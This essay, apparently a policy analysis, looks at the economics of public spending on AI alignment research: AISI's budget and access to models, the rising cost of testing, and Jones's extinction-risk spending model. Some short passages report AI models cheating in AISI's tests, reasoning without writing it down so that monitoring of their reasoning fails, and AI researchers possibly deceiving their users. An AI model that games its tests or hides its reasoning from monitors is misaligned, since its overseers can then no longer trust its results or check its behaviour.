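There is some evidence against a shortage of people, which would limit what extra money could buy. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted applications. If those were nearly as good as the winners, funding them too would have bought nearly as much progress per pound. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has also recruited leading technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. They still advise the institute against becoming a research funder, because they think its staff should concentrate on work that only AISI can do.

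Access to the technology is a much bigger obstacle in AI safety research than in energy research. A university can buy a solar panel and take it apart, but AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A longer interruption could have left it with no new models on which to spend much of its testing budget.

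The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, so it is better equipped than its £66 million budget suggests. But testing is getting more expensive. An AI agent can often solve harder tasks with more computing power, so a cheap test may miss a dangerous ability. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some future budget growth may therefore only maintain the current quality of testing.

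Successful alignment methods could spread quickly because a handful of companies make the leading models, whereas a new energy technology has to replace power stations, boilers and cars that last for decades. But buyers have a financial reason to choose a cheaper solar panel, while companies need some other reason to adopt a safeguard that makes a model slower or more likely to refuse requests.

Energy research and alignment research both have spillovers that work against their goals. American geothermal research produced drill bits that mostly helped oil and gas companies, and the evaluators counted this as a benefit. In alignment, training a model to do what people want also makes it a better product, and sales of that product can fund more powerful models. Someone worried about AI might have to count faster AI progress as a harm, so the net benefit of an alignment project could be negative.

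The most serious difference is that the systems alignment researchers study keep changing. A cheaper way to refine silicon stays useful for decades because sunlight doesn't change in response to better solar panels. Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful safeguard today, but it will be much less useful if later models reason without writing it down. If a method lost a third of its value every year, only 13% would be left after five years. Mathematical results may last longer, since a proof that covers every possible system also covers future ones if its assumptions hold.

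### Does AI make alignment research cheaper?

AI already replaces some of the work. Developers use AI to speed up AI research, and AI agents may also work on safety research, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026). In July, AISI's engineers described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning funding because it expected commercial models to acquire most of the same skills.

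These examples don't give a cost per alignment result, and the saving from using AI depends heavily on how much of the work is checking. Suppose a project costs $1 million, with $700,000 spent on ideas, code and experiments and $300,000 on checking the results. If AI cuts the first part by 90%, the total falls by 63% to $370,000. If the AI also cheats, as all five models did in AISI's tests, checking might cost twice as much. The total would then be $670,000, a saving of 33%.

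The saving should be largest for mathematical proofs, which a simple program can check, and smallest for questions such as whether a model is deceiving its users, because the AI doing the research might have the same fault as the AI it is studying.

Cheaper research also doesn't guarantee that alignment catches up with capabilities. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, each new generation of models arrives sooner but with the same number of unsolved problems. The prospect of cheaper research is a reason to save some of the money for later, but work on how to check AI systems that do research is an exception, because everything they produce afterwards depends on it.

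### Valuing the spending without a measure of progress

Economists can work around the missing unit by assuming how much risk the money removes. The best-known attempt is Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

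In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending part of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. The risk depends on spending x like this:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. To set α, Jones assumes in his baseline that spending a year of the country's GDP on the problem would remove half of the removable risk. He also assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, that arrives after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations.

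| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 10% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Future people count, equal in number to today's population | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend falls slightly if spending is very effective, because the job takes less money, and falls to zero if spending is ineffective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in a third of them. The simulations treated every effectiveness value from 0% to 99% as equally likely. That range isn't based on data about alignment research, so the results mostly reflect Jones's uncertainty.

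The March 2025 version of the model also appears to overstate how much spending is justified. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or a quarter of the cost. The overstatement seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of a ten-year period.

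Putting both in years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The best spending is then zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The 5% and 10% risks are the median estimates from the survey of AI researchers, so the model can still justify very large budgets, but only for people who think the risk is much higher than Jones's baseline.

Actual budgets are tiny by comparison, so what matters for them is the return on the first few hundred million dollars. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The highest estimate of public alignment spending, $114 million a year, would therefore pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by one in 30 million. That sounds like an easy test to pass, but it depends on the shape of the curve:

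| How spending reduces risk | Value of the risk that $100 million removes |
|---|---|
| Jones's curve, where early dollars all do about equally well | About $40 million |
| A logarithmic curve, where each doubling does equally well | About $470 billion |

Both rows assume that the risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The logarithmic row also assumes that the field has already spent $100 million, so another $100 million doubles the total. Despite the shared assumptions, the return on that next $100 million differs between the rows by a factor of more than 10,000.

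### High returns or unknown returns?

People who expect high returns have a reasonable argument. Young fields usually contain some easy problems, and alignment has had substantial funding for only a few years. A small institute has produced tools that other governments use and found flaws that companies fixed. Even a 1% chance that the logarithmic curve is right would give the next $100 million an expected value of about $4.7 billion.

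But that 1% is a guess, and the same reasoning would justify almost any programme presented as reducing the risk of extinction. It would also justify one that made things worse by speeding up AI development, unless someone could tell that it was harmful. The tools and fixes show that the money bought something useful, but not how much it reduced the risk.

The budget ratio can't show whether public money buys comparable progress in alignment, because the ratio would be the same on either curve. It implies high returns only if we assume that progress is roughly logarithmic and that alignment is not much harder than energy. There is almost no evidence for the second assumption.

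Results from the first grants may not help much in judging whether public money buys comparable progress in alignment. In the American energy review, three of 39 programmes produced nearly three-quarters of the return. If one alignment project in 13 succeeded on that scale, 60 grants would almost certainly include at least one success. If only one in 500 did, there would be an 89% chance that none of the 60 succeeded, even though a single success might be valuable enough to pay for all 500.
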